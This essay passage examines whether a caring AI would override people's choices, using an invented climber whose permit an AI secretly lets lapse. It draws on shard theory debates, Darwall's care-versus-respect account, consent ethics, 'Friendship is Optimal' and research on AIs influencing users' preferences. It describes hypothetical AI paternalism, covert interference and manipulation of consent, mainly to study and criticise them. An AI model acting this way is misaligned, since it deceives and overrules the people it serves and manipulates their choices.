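In the model, the AI compares outcomes and acts when acting would lead to a better one. Shard theorists doubt that learned values have to work this way. Turner imagines a fondness for candy as a large bundle of habits, such as grabbing candy when it is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. A person who lost the salivating habit would still value candy. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. Turner concludes that values can be imperfect, or "nonrobust", and still lead to good decisions.

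Turner contrasts this with an AI that searches for whatever plan an evaluator would score highest, and so has a reason to look for mistakes in the scoring. He describes a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. If she makes the child care about her evaluations, he will look for anything she would rate as hard work, including ways of fooling her. If she makes him care about working hard, he has no reason to fool himself, because he would then get less work done.

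This is a serious objection to the claim that the AI ranks outcomes by a welfare measure. Its care for the climber might consist of habits such as checking the forecast for her, warning her about a frayed rope and calling for help when she is overdue. An AI could have these habits without comparing all her possible winters and choosing the best one. Similarly, people can care about a friend for decades without considering whether to hide her passport to stop her from travelling.

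But an AI can override her without trying to maximise her welfare. It only has to consider letting her permit application lapse while processing it, and have values that on balance favour doing so. An AI whose care is active only in some situations might let the application lapse and never think about her late nights. Her freedom would then depend on which situations happened to activate its care.

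In the candy example, some parts of the value also matter much more than others. Turner says that if someone's concept of candy were swapped for the concept of a flower, the person would probably have a strange flower-value and eat flowers when hungry. Removing the habit of leaving people's decisions to them might change care as little as removing salivation changes a love of candy, or it might turn care into something people would not recognise.

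Turner came close to accepting this in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment. Dai had argued that even if one of an AI's objectives concerned humans, it might have to care about them in exactly the right way to avoid various dystopias. Turner rejected one reading of this, that an AI's values must be good enough to survive a search for plans that exploit their flaws. But he found it plausible that people's fate could depend sensitively on how the AI's human-related values influence its decisions. In that case, he said, the AI might have to learn many "niceness parameters" to treat people well, which might be very hard.

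λ could be one of those parameters. In the invented example, with intervention cheap, lowering it from 10 to 0 takes the AI from overriding one choice to overriding all four, and the rest of its care stays the same. Whether training would give it a reasonable value is a separate question, but Turner's general defence of imperfect values does not show that this particular imperfection is harmless.

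Turner still thinks that an AI with many separate influences on its decisions would be much safer than one with a single goal. He thinks getting part of its motivation right is substantially easier than getting all of it right, and he argues that if more values influence its decisions, there is a better chance that some of them are good. That makes the AI more likely to care about the climber to some extent. But the decision would still depend on the AI's own values, and she would have no say in it.

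### What reflection might do to care

An AI's first, patchy set of values might also change. Dai asked how shards would resolve their conflicts, and what they would turn into once the AI had thought about itself and settled into a stable state. Dai also asked what would correct a distorted version of human values in one of the shards before that point. Turner called these great points. He said that shard theory might still run into a difficulty familiar from other approaches to alignment, and that he wanted to be ready to recognise it.

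Turner gave part of an answer elsewhere, where he imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but whose daydreams about dogs interfere with its work. It ends up with fewer of both than it could have had, so it has reason, by both values, to improve how it makes decisions. Turner expects many such agents to become expected-utility maximisers, which choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. But he thinks they would reject any rule that foreseeably led to results that were bizarre by the standards of their original values, such as filling half the universe with something only vaguely like a dog.

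Dai raised three worries about this. The shards might choose a bad rule by mistake, competition might push AIs into becoming maximisers before they were ready, and a rule that suited the AI might not suit humans. The third is the most relevant to paternalism. If the AI's original values gave the climber's decisions no weight, a future in which she made no decisions would not seem bizarre by those values.

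Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out a general argument that advanced AI would end up maximising something. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose something it values. Sophisticated systems are unlikely to be this easy to exploit, so they will probably be maximisers. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* disputes this, pointing out that chess programs are far better than humans at chess without pursuing anything outside the game. It also cites an argument that an agent can avoid exploitation without having preferences about every possible state of the world, as long as it refuses any action that would complete a losing series.

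The override argument does not depend much on who is right about this. An expected-utility maximiser could give enormous weight to people's choices, and an agent that maximised nothing could still lose one permit. Maximising widens the problem, because a maximiser would look for every case where it could do some good by overriding someone's choice.

Soares doubts that the values developers want would survive reflection at all. He criticises *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, in which Turner describes how simple training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Turner uses diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. In his scenario, developers give the AI tasks, from walking to a diamond to winning chess games and solving mazes, and reward it near a diamond after each one.

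In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares objects that tasks hard enough to teach an AI to think would also give it goals about understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. It might also learn to value glittering things, or being close to diamonds. Once the AI reflected, the outcome would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts between these goals. He notes that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers or less about the people in front of them.

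Turner replied that an AI that cared strongly about diamonds when it settled its values would reject any rule that produced no diamonds. He accepted that reflection can remove a shard, for example when it directly conflicts with other powerful shards. A dislike of outsiders opposes kindness, and a person may not endorse it on reflection. When shards only compete for energy or materials, he expected the AI to divide these resources between them, so an AI that liked both diamonds and staples could make some of each.

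This is more reassuring in the diamond case than in the climber's. Caring about her and leaving her decisions to her usually lead to the same action, but when they conflict, they call for opposite actions. If the AI's care for her is strong and its habit of leaving her alone is weak, Turner's account suggests that it might reason its way out of the habit.

A commenter on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* argues that having an urge to eat ice cream whenever one sees it is very different from believing that eating ice cream is morally valuable. People plan around their urges, and the commenter expects many of an AI's safety properties to be weak additions that its main reasoning works around in the same way. An AI with an urge not to tamper with the climber's application might build a booking system that automatically rejects dangerous trips, so that it never has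 to touch her application.

Another commenter replies that reflection is a situation like any other, so developers could make an AI reflect during training and reward it for reaching the right conclusions. Developers might, for instance, reward it for concluding that people's choices matter even when they choose badly. The commenter leaves open how much of what an AI learns in ordinary tasks would carry over to its reflection without such training.

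Reflection might also remove the AI's care, ending both the paternalism and any protection the care gave. In an exchange with Christiano, Oliver Habryka says he expects the concept of kindness to change in unpredictable ways as minds become more powerful, so current humans might not get what they want from it. Christiano doubts that humans, at least, would lose nearly all their kindness to existing creatures by thinking for longer. Soares thinks an uncontrolled AI is more likely to kill people, but says the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting it to keep them alive and warp them in a direction it prefers. He puts the chance of that at one in a thousand or more.

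## How caring for someone differs from respecting them

Stephen Darwall thinks that respecting a person is a different attitude from caring about her, so someone can care about her, judge her welfare correctly and still wrong her. On this view, an AI that overrides the climber's decision out of concern for her may really care about her, but it wrongs her by failing to respect her.

### Wanting good things for someone's sake

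In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) describes caring about someone as wanting her life to go well, and wanting this for her sake. A person can want her life to go well without wanting it for her sake. Mill observed that people can come to want money for itself because they have long associated it with what it buys. Darwall thinks a desire for someone's welfare could arise in much the same way, without any concern for her. If her life goes badly, a person with only that desire is frustrated, while someone who cares about her is sad for her.

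The difference matters if reward shapes an AI's values. If developers reward an AI for raising people's well-being, it might come to care about high well-being and not about the people who have it. It could behave like a caring AI for years, but it would see no loss in replacing the climber with someone who was easier to make happy.

Darwall defines welfare as what it would be rational to want for a person for her sake, so he explains welfare in terms of care. Most theories instead define welfare first and then describe care as wanting it. Darwall's approach can look backwards, like defining truth as whatever people ought to believe. He replies with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends could agree on every fact about him and still disagree over whether the belief is good for him. Darwall thinks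 they can only be disagreeing about whether someone who cared about the novelist should want him to have that belief.

The definition explains what the friends are arguing about, but not which of them is right. Two AIs that understood it could still disagree about whether the climber's pleasant, ignorant winter was good for her. The definition also depends on care being a recognisable psychological state. Darwall supports this with research on human sympathy, but whatever an AI learned about helping people might not be that state.

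Someone who cares about a person judges his welfare from an outside point of view. A man with depression may agree that an evening with friends would do him good and still see no reason to go, because he thinks he isn't worth caring about. A friend who sympathises with him thinks his welfare is important even though he does not. This is one of the best things about care. But it also means the friend treats what the man wants as only one of the facts that bear on what would be good for him.

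### The daughter and the broccoli

A small child refuses to eat her vegetables. In his 2006 article, Darwall says that her parents should consider how unpleasant the meal will be for her and how insisting might affect her later, but they can give her protest little or no weight of its own. In middle age, the daughter moves back in with her parents and still doesn't want to eat broccoli.

The parents conscientiously weigh the benefits of a better diet against her making her own decisions, which they count as a real part of her well-being. They conclude that she would be better off in the long run if they nagged her into eating her greens. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but he assumes for the sake of argument that they are right. Even then, he says, their reasoning contains "one or two thoughts too many", because they treated her decision as part of her welfare when it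 should have settled the matter.

The parents valued their daughter's autonomy as one of the benefits that make her life go well, and they were willing to trade it against the others. Darwall thinks she also has a claim to autonomy, so she may demand, within limits, that other people leave her decisions to her, whether or not deciding benefits her. An AI would be reasoning like these parents if it left the climber's choices alone only while control was worth more to her than safety.

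*The Space Between Second-Personal Respect and Rational Care* (Kong, 2015) describes Darwall's other standard example, in which someone is standing on your foot. Your pain is a reason for him to move. If you tell him to get off, you give him another reason, which comes from your authority over your own foot and would hold even if you felt no pain.

Darwall's broccoli case sets a stricter standard than Dworkin's definition of paternalism. The parents only urge their daughter to eat, and she is free to refuse, but Darwall objects to their urging her over her protests. An AI that told the climber once that the route was dangerous would be giving her information. If it raised the subject every morning after she had asked it to stop, it would be treating her decision as still open, even if it never interfered with her permit.

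### Whose interference counts

Someone who values autonomy as a benefit could reply that the parents would have left their daughter alone if they had given it enough weight. Darwall describes a case in which extra weight makes no difference. In it, seeing you interfere with A's autonomy would shock B into giving up a plan to interfere with C in exactly the same way. If autonomy is a good to promote, you have no reason on balance to leave A alone, because one interference happens either way. But if A has a claim to autonomy, A can demand that you not interfere, whatever B is about to do to C.

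A reason is agent-neutral if it is the same for everyone, such as a reason to reduce the amount of interference in the world. It is agent-relative if it refers to the person who acts, such as a reason not to interfere with people oneself. The difference between the two is greater if B is planning to interfere with two people, a variation that Darwall does not discuss.

| What you do | Interferences by anyone | Interferences by you |
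|---|---|---|
| B plans one; you interfere with A | 1 | 1 |
| B plans one; you leave A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B plans two; you interfere with A | 1 | 1 |
| B plans two; you leave A alone | 2 | 0 |

An agent that wants as little interference as possible is indifferent in Darwall's original case and interferes with A in the variation, whereas an agent that respects A's claim leaves A alone in both cases.

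A powerful AI could face such choices often. It could lose the climber's permit and let the story leak, which might frighten a travel company out of secretly steering thousands of its customers. If the AI valued autonomy as an outcome, training it to value autonomy more would strengthen its reason to use her this way and make things worse for her.

Darwall calls the rule against interfering a "deontological constraint", but he allows that it can be one reason among several and that strong enough opposing reasons might defeat it, so a person's claim against interference need not be absolute. The claim differs from a benefit because it is a demand on a particular agent about that agent's own conduct. Whether developers could build an AI's objectives around such a demand is a separate technical question.

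Darwall also argues that people cannot consistently deny one another this authority. Anyone who makes a claim on someone else assumes that both can act on reasons that come from each other's standing as free and rational agents. This argument is good against a neighbour who demands respect and gives none, but weaker against an agent that never makes demands and only arranges outcomes. An AI that quietly loses permits may be such an agent.

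### What is wrong with being overruled for one's own good

Mill worried that outsiders would misjudge what is good for a person. Darwall thinks this is not the main objection to paternalism. The objection also weakens as an AI's judgement improves. A good explanation of why paternalism is wrong should therefore still apply when the paternalist is right about what is good for the person.

Many philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with paternalism by saying that it insults people. Seana Shiffrin holds that a paternalist takes over a matter that is someone else's to control, substituting her own judgement or agency for theirs because she regards hers as better. Shiffrin thinks this conveys a special insult to people who can run their own lives. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives an example of how little interference is needed to insult someone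 in this way. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and his brother Malcolm doubts that he will last the first week. Every morning Malcolm buys up all of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may well help him, but he treats him like a child.

Fox agrees that this is insulting but denies that the insult is special, since a burglar also treats his victim as someone whose rights don't count. Fox says both cases lack recognition respect, which people owe to every moral agent. Appraisal respect depends instead on how good someone is at something. A person who won't admit that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but does her no moral wrong. By the same reasoning, an AI can correctly believe that it forecasts avalanches better than the climber does without insulting her, but it does insult her if it acts as if the decision were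 not hers.

Fox also thinks genuine concern softens the insult. Someone who interferes for another person's sake at least acknowledges that that person matters, which a burglar does not. Concern also partly excuses the paternalist, because it is evidence of good character and because people have a duty to help one another, which sometimes requires them to act before they can be sure help is needed.

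Much of this excuse would not apply to an AI. A father who rushes in too early has little time to think and can easily misread the situation. The AI had months to consider the climber's application and could have asked her about it at any point. Fox also applies the softening only to people who act out of concern for the individual. He imagines an impartial utilitarian who travels around interfering with people to raise total happiness and might make someone happier without caring about him at all. An AI that valued only high well-being would be much like this utilitarian.

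Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, argue against the common belief that paternalism is less wrong between people who are close. They argue that neither beneficence nor better knowledge of the other person justifies that belief. If they are right, an AI's interference is probably no less wrong because it knows the climber well and wants what is good for her. Fox could accept this, since he mainly claims that a caring paternalist deserves less blame.

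Secret interference is hard to explain on one version of the insult view. Nicolas Cornell, whose account Fox criticises, holds that paternalism is wrong to the extent that it expresses something insulting. He describes a park ranger who puts up a sign forbidding people to climb some rocks because he wants to protect rare lichens. Climbers could reasonably read the sign as a claim to know better than they do, so Cornell counts it as paternalistic. An AI that lost a permit without leaving a trace would express nothing to anyone. An account that counts the lichen sign as paternalistic but not the lost permit is flawed.

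The philosopher Jonathan Parry's explanation applies to secret acts as well as open ones. A 2026 London School of Economics announcement, *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)*, summarises his new paper. People have a right to control how others use their bodies and property, and Parry argues that competent people have a similar right to control how others use their good. In the abstract of a 2024 talk with the same title, he says that once someone has rejected a beneficial intervention, others may not justify it by pointing to the benefit. On this account, an AI that knew the climber did not want protection could not use her safety as its reason for losing the permit, just as it could not use her car without asking. It would need another justification, such as its need for the aircraft, and that would be a poor one.

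*Paternalism and Exclusion* compares an earlier version of Parry's account with those of Daniel Groll and David Enoch, who also hold that a person's will can exclude her good as a reason. Groll imagines a doctor who treats a patient's refusal of an operation as one consideration in working out what would be best for her. She might well be annoyed, because she meant her refusal to make that question irrelevant. Groll and Enoch think the wrong lies in the paternalist's motive, whereas Parry thinks the benefit no longer counts in favour of the act at all.

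The paper objects to Parry with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Tom wants to kill himself to express his disappointment at missing out on a job, or perhaps on a rabbit he hoped to adopt. He is competent and not mentally ill, he has refused his friends' appeals, and he knows that he would probably change his mind. If his competent refusal means that his own good can't justify intervening, nobody may stop him for his own sake. The paper calls this conclusion implausible and proposes weighing the ordinary reasons for and against intervening.

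A strict anti-paternalist could accept that Tom's friends must stand back, but most people would find that very hard to believe. His case suggests that a person's claim to decide can be overridden when the harm is final and the wish is temporary. That gives an AI little reason to stop the climber, who took two years over her decision and wants to come home alive. But if a claim to decide is always weighed against possible harm, the AI will leave her free to climb only as long as it gives her claim a great deal of weight.

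### Care that already includes respect

Philosophers who write about care can instead reply to Darwall that the parents with the broccoli were not caring well, because good carers pay attention to how the other person responds. Eva Kittay builds this into her definition of good care. *Does Care Need Completing?* (Engster, 2026) explains that, for Kittay, care needs "completion", meaning that the recipient must endorse the benefit, explicitly or implicitly. If good care always requires endorsement, it cannot be paternalistic.

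Engster argues in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* that this requirement neither reliably separates good care from bad nor protects people effectively against paternalistic abuse. It could fail in the climber's case, because her enjoyment of a winter on the easier hills might pass for implicit endorsement. The climber whom the AI turned into a kayaker endorses her new life with enthusiasm. An AI that can influence what people endorse can produce the endorsement its care requires. Endorsement also tends to come after the AI has acted. When the AI loses the permit, it can only predict that she will be content.

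Engster prefers an objective standard that adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect to Darwall's theory of rational care. That he has to add respect supports Darwall's view that wanting what is good for someone does not include respecting them. The disagreement is partly about which attitudes to call care. But if an AI has learned only to want what is good for people, a broader definition of care won't protect the climber.

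White, in *Love First*, goes further and tries to derive respect from love. Judaism, Christianity and some strands of Buddhism tell people to love everyone, and White argues that this is possible even though nobody can know everyone. White's example is Jack Miller, who buys toys for all the young Millers before a family reunion, including children he has never met. He loves the Millers, whoever they turn out to be, and his love extends to a new baby without further effort. White calls this general love. If an AI cared about humans, most of its care would presumably have to be like this, because it would cover billions of people, many of them not yet born.

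White argues that a being whose only love was a general love for all human beings would respect them. It would not treat them as interchangeable, as Sophie does in one example when she secretly takes medicine from her friend Jan to give to her friend Eva, who needs it moderately more. Sophie would do the same to Eva if their needs were reversed, and White thinks both friends could reasonably feel that she doesn't love them enough. Such a being also wouldn't override a person's choices to benefit her, because loving people well means giving weight to their decisions and projects as well as their welfare. Ordinary people can't love everyone in this way without giving up the special love they have for friends and family. White thinks they should still come as close as they can, which requires at least respecting everyone.

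If White is right, care and respect have a common source, and the climber can complain that the AI loved her badly. But White is describing what it takes to love well, and says that an attitude can fall short of this and still be love. An AI's care could fall short in the same way, so White's argument gives no reason to expect that an AI that learned to care about people in training would also respect them.

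### People who cannot make claims

Respecting a toddler's decisions does little to help the toddler. Kong reads Darwall as saying that people have the authority to have others defer to their choices only if they can make demands on others and answer for their own conduct in return. Kong gives the example of a woman whose husband takes up increasingly extreme sports. She can argue with him and object to the time and money he spends, but she may not force him to stop. If her fifteen-year-old son did the same, she could choose for him.

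Kong worries about people with impaired capacity, who on this reading are owed care but not respect. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, separates the two less sharply. Under the Act, the question is whether someone can make a particular decision at a particular time. If she can't, those who decide in her best interests must still encourage her to take part and must consider her feelings, beliefs and values. Kong argues that they owe her respect even then. *The Duty Against Paternalism* holds that children and people who lack mental competence can be free even though they are not autonomous, so others should respect their choices too and intervene only with consent. But it allows the consent to come after the intervention, which gives a confident carer wide latitude to act first.

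A man with severe dementia may no longer understand that he needs to eat. His nurses can show respect in how they feed him, for instance by offering food and waiting instead of forcing it on him, but they can't learn what he needs by respecting him. They have to form a view of what is good for him and care enough to act on it several times a day.

Darwall's threshold is whether someone can make claims and answer them, and the climber can do that however clever an AI is. A superintelligent AI might mistakenly put everyone in the toddler's position, because the climber's judgement could look as poor next to its own as a toddler's does next to hers, but the threshold doesn't depend on that comparison.

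Respect without care can be bleak, even for competent adults. An AI that respected the climber but didn't care about her would process her permit promptly and never lie to her. It would also watch the avalanche sweep the route and say nothing unless she asked. If she broke a leg and couldn't call for help, it could leave her there without overriding any of her decisions. Some philosophers would say that respect includes a duty to rescue, which would cover the broken leg but not most of the small, unasked kindnesses that people hope for from those who care about them.

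### Norms for agents with different values

Parents, nurses and friends usually share many values with the people they look after, but an AI might share very few. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for guidance in the traditions that help people with different values live together. Clippy is Yudkowsky's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it takes everyone apart for material. Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would have a similar reason to take people apart, because human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn atoms into pleasure.

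Carlsmith says both lack what he calls niceness. Nice agents give other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. They also respect boundaries, which mark some matters as a particular person's business. One of his examples is Jim, who sits around drunk watching trashy television. A utilitarian might note that Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart, but Carlsmith says a liberal traditionally asks only whether Jim is breaking the law or hurting anyone. He calls preferences about what others do within their own sphere "meddling preferences".

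Carlsmith then imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love making paperclips. Liberals don't object to them, even if they fill their gardens with boxes of paperclips. Over time the sect grows rich by fair means and comes to control most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps a large and secure private domain. Carlsmith would regard a universe of paperclips as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks creating one this way would be a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things.

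He is mostly concerned with how humans should behave, including towards AIs, but an AI could follow the same norms towards humans. An AI that cared about people's welfare but gave their choices no weight would have meddling preferences about everybody's life. Respecting boundaries would also offer some protection if the AI's idea of welfare were wrong, since an AI that stayed out of Jim's living room could be quite mistaken about what was good for him and still do him little harm.

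Carlsmith accepts that the boundaries are often hard to draw. Parents, for example, have authority over their children but may not abuse them, even in private. He also notes that much of the practical benefit of tolerance comes from letting agents of roughly equal power cooperate, so a far stronger AI might have to value tolerance for its own sake. Some minimal versions of these norms would also permit a future without love, joy or consciousness, so those things will last only if someone with enough power cares about them.

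A utilitarian can object that none of this requires a separate ethic. If utility includes everyone's preferences, Jim knows best what he enjoys, and his opinion about his own living room counts most because he spends the most time there. People also care a great deal about being free to do as they like at home as long as they harm nobody. A utilitarian who counts all of this will usually leave Jim alone.

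Whether a utilitarian who adds up preferences would let a climber attempt a dangerous route depends on the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her wish to climb counts for 40, and that a million strangers each have a slight preference, counting for 0.0001, that nobody take such risks. The strangers' preferences add up to 100, so she stays at home. The utilitarian could leave them out on the grounds that the climb is none of the strangers' business. But then someone has to decide whose business it is before adding anything up, and Carlsmith uses boundaries to decide that. Carlsmith rejects a pure ethic of satisfying preferences partly because it would count sadists' wishes along with everyone else's.

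## What consent can settle when the carer can influence the answer

People can consent to things that would otherwise wrong them. The climber's bookings are her own business, but if she asks an AI to manage them, it doesn't wrong her by reading her messages and spending her money. An AI that cared about people might seek similar permission to make much larger changes to their lives. How much that permission justifies depends on how the AI got it, because a powerful AI could influence whether people agree.

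### What makes permission valid

Medicine was slow to require consent. According to Pistilli and Trevelin's *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), the Hippocratic tradition told physicians to conceal most things from their patients, and the medical atrocities of the Second World War helped to discredit that attitude. Since the 1970s, bioethicists have held that for consent to be valid, the patient must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. Her consent is not valid if delirium leaves her unable to decide, if her surgeon hides a serious risk, or if her family pressures her by threatening to abandon her. Without valid consent, Pistilli and Trevelin say, even a beneficial procedure is impermissible if it significantly affects her body or privacy.

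Consent can also make an act permissible when concern for the person's welfare alone would rule it out. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger gets no medical benefit and runs some risk, so a surgeon who considered only the donor's health would refuse to operate. The donor's consent makes the operation acceptable. This makes sense if autonomy is a claim, because a person can waive her own claim. An expected benefit gives a surgeon a reason to offer an operation, but the surgeon can't treat that benefit as a waiver of the patient's claim.

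An AI could easily get a yes that fails these conditions. It would know far more about the climber's prospects than it could tell her, so it would have to choose what to mention, and its choice might determine her answer. If it also controlled the flights, the forecasts and her bank account, it could make refusing very unpleasant without threatening her.

### Agreement that the AI has arranged

Iceman's 2012 story "Friendship is Optimal", as summarised on the fiction wiki TV Tropes, is about an AI that has to get people's consent. Hanna, who runs a games studio, builds the AI to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies" in an online game. The AI invents a way to move people's minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies. It may not do this to anyone, or alter anyone's mind, without their spoken or written consent, and it may not coerce them into agreeing.

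These rules protect almost nobody, because consent does not have to be informed and the AI's definition of coercion does not cover arranging someone's circumstances until he agrees. Lars, who cares mainly about money and status, agrees after the AI gets him drunk. He spends a miserable month as a pony before learning that the AI could have altered him to enjoy it. He admits that he would have refused the alteration at first and asks why the AI didn't arrange things so that he would want it, then realises that it did.

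The AI also treats agreement as permanent but keeps asking after every refusal. According to TV Tropes, any agreement counts, even one given in anger or frustration. Suppose a daily request has a 1 percent chance of getting a person to agree, independent of the other days. The chance that she agrees at least once in 300 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, so her consent would mostly measure how long she can keep refusing.

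A better rule could ban alcohol and repeated requests, but persuasion is harder to deal with. Bukal, a reader who commented on the story, liked how it showed that even a free conversation with a superintelligence will probably leave a person in whatever state of mind the superintelligence chose. Such an AI might not need to lie, because if it could predict how the climber would react to every true sentence about avalanches, it could pick the ones that would make her stay at home.

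But an AI that never said anything persuasive could not warn her about a frayed rope. One test of whether its influence is acceptable is whether it would have told her the same facts if it had expected them to make her refuse. Another is whether she would still agree after learning how it had chosen what to say. Both tests are hard for anyone else to apply, since the AI may be the only one who knows what it would have said. They still rule out many tactics, such as presenting the risks only when she is tired or lonely.

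According to the essay *MLP*, about half of the story's readers see a utopia and about half see a horrifying dystopia. Iceman has since become sceptical of one argument for expecting such disasters. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he sees no good reason to think that training would create a hidden agent with goals different from the ones it was trained on. The problem with consent doesn't depend on that argument, because the AI in the story pursues the goal Hanna gave it and obeys her restrictions to the letter.

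### Approval from someone the AI has changed

The climber who became a kayaker might thank the AI for changing her, but an AI that aims at later approval has a reason to produce that approval. This weakens the case for going by her later opinion, even if people's wants generally improve with experience.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how this happens with a man called Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings at the time of each showing, one showing scores −100, two score 0 and three score 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If only his final opinion counts, even one showing scores 100, because the converted Bob approves of his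 own conversion. Carroll and colleagues call this carte blanche for influence.

They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences an AI should serve when preferences can change. All eight either encourage influence that people may not want or make the AI so cautious that it does very little. Five of them would work out like this for the climber:

| Preferences that judge the AI | What the AI could do |
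|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Turn her into a kayaker, if she enjoys it for long enough to outweigh her earlier objections |
| Hers at the end | Turn her into a kayaker by any method that leaves her glad |
| Hers at the start | Keep her climbing after she would have lost interest |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Serve tastes that she would have developed anyway, including bad ones |
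| Those of every self she could become | Only what the climber and the kayaker would both accept, which may be nothing |

Judging by her original preferences can still lead the AI to influence her, even though it looks like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

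Limiting how far ahead the AI plans would prevent some slow schemes, such as a year of articles about sea kayaking, but not clickbait, which works immediately and damages the user's trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same ratings can fit a different story in which the influence looks good. Suppose Bob is a child who hates music lessons but will one day love them. His ratings before and after could match the conspiracy theorist's, yet many people would approve of the lessons. The ratings alone therefore can't show whether a change was legitimate. We also need to know how it happened, especially whether the person had a chance to understand and refuse it.

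Economics has a similar gap because the first welfare theorem takes people's preferences as given. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. If an AI made the climber want a kayak and then sold her one at a fair price, the sale would look like a gain for both sides. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) argues that satisfying a preference someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed herself.

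Perrier makes each person's welfare depend on her goods, her rights over her own choices, and the institutions that govern things like manipulation and delegation. A version of the theorem still holds if the economy prices, assigns or otherwise controls these influences on people's choices. But it assumes that someone has already dealt with manipulation, and doesn't show how. More usefully, the model holds a person's protected rights fixed when it compares outcomes. The comparison leaves out whether enough kayaks would compensate the climber for losing a protected right, so this part of her autonomy is closer to a constraint than to a benefit.

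### What people would want if they knew more

People sometimes ask for things that would ruin them, as Soares points out, so a caring AI might look past a request to what the person would want if she understood more. Yudkowsky (2004) develops this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred would probably be happy with any of these.

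In other cases, a person's volition is further from what she says. Yudkowsky measures this "distance" by how hard it would be to explain her volition to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the explanation incomprehensible. If an avalanche has swept the route, the climber's volition to stay at home is a short distance away. If she would give up climbing only after years of study and argument about risk, her volition to give it up is at least a medium distance away.

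Yudkowsky thinks friends should not go beyond the short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". People are bad at working out what others would want, he says, and evolution has made them too eager to interfere for other people's good. But he thinks different precautions apply to superhuman helpers. He imagines a genie that tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred orders it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. He therefore asks friends to hold back mostly because they are unreliable, which is much like Mill's argument about outsiders. That reasoning would protect the climber less from an AI that predicted her well.

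His proposal is about humanity as a whole. The AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, could think faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky was trying to avoid an overprotective AI. He gives the story "With Folded Hands", in which robots shield people from pain without regard for their liberty, as an example of a future gone wrong. The wishes the AI predicted would include people's wish for freedom. He hoped the result would be a few background rules that everyone could learn, rather than an AI that managed every detail of people's lives. The procedure was also meant only as a starting point, and would replace itself or shut down if people's predicted wishes were against it.

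Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should be slow to act on a predicted yes and listen carefully for a predicted no. If humanity's distant descendants would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it might stop them from destroying what they have. Later in the essay he decided that such rules might not belong in the starting procedure. They restrain an AI with grand plans, but they don't help the climber much, because a predicted no would be a reason to stop her. Yudkowsky accepts that the predictable horror of a person's future self may outweigh her present decision.

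Whether acting on a predicted wish is respectful depends partly on whether the AI could have asked. If the climber is unconscious with a broken leg, rescuers have no better guide than what she would say. If she is awake and an avalanche has swept the route, the AI can tell her and ask what she wants, so it doesn't need to predict. If she still wants to go and the AI stops her because it predicts she would consent to being stopped, it overrides her actual refusal, even if the prediction is perfect and based entirely on her own values.

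Yudkowsky's method is easier to defend for questions that no individual could settle for herself, such as which background rules everyone should live under. Some people will dislike the rules whatever they are, and the predicted wishes of all humanity are a fairer basis for choosing them than the preferences of a few programmers. But someone still has to decide which improvements to a person the prediction should assume. Carroll and colleagues class the method with objectives that privilege one version of a person's preferences, and note that choosing that version requires a moral judgement.

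Ben-Moshe suggests a limit on such judgements. He thinks overruling someone in the name of her better self is easier to justify if she could come to accept that self's authority by deliberating than if she would accept it only after a blow to the head or a conversion that bypassed her reason. This would exclude some of the worst cases, but a very persuasive AI might be able to lead the climber by argument to several incompatible conclusions, each of which she "could" reach. As Ben-Moshe says, once she actually accepts her better self's authority, she is consenting and the question of paternalism no longer arises, so the appeal to her better self matters only while she still disagrees.

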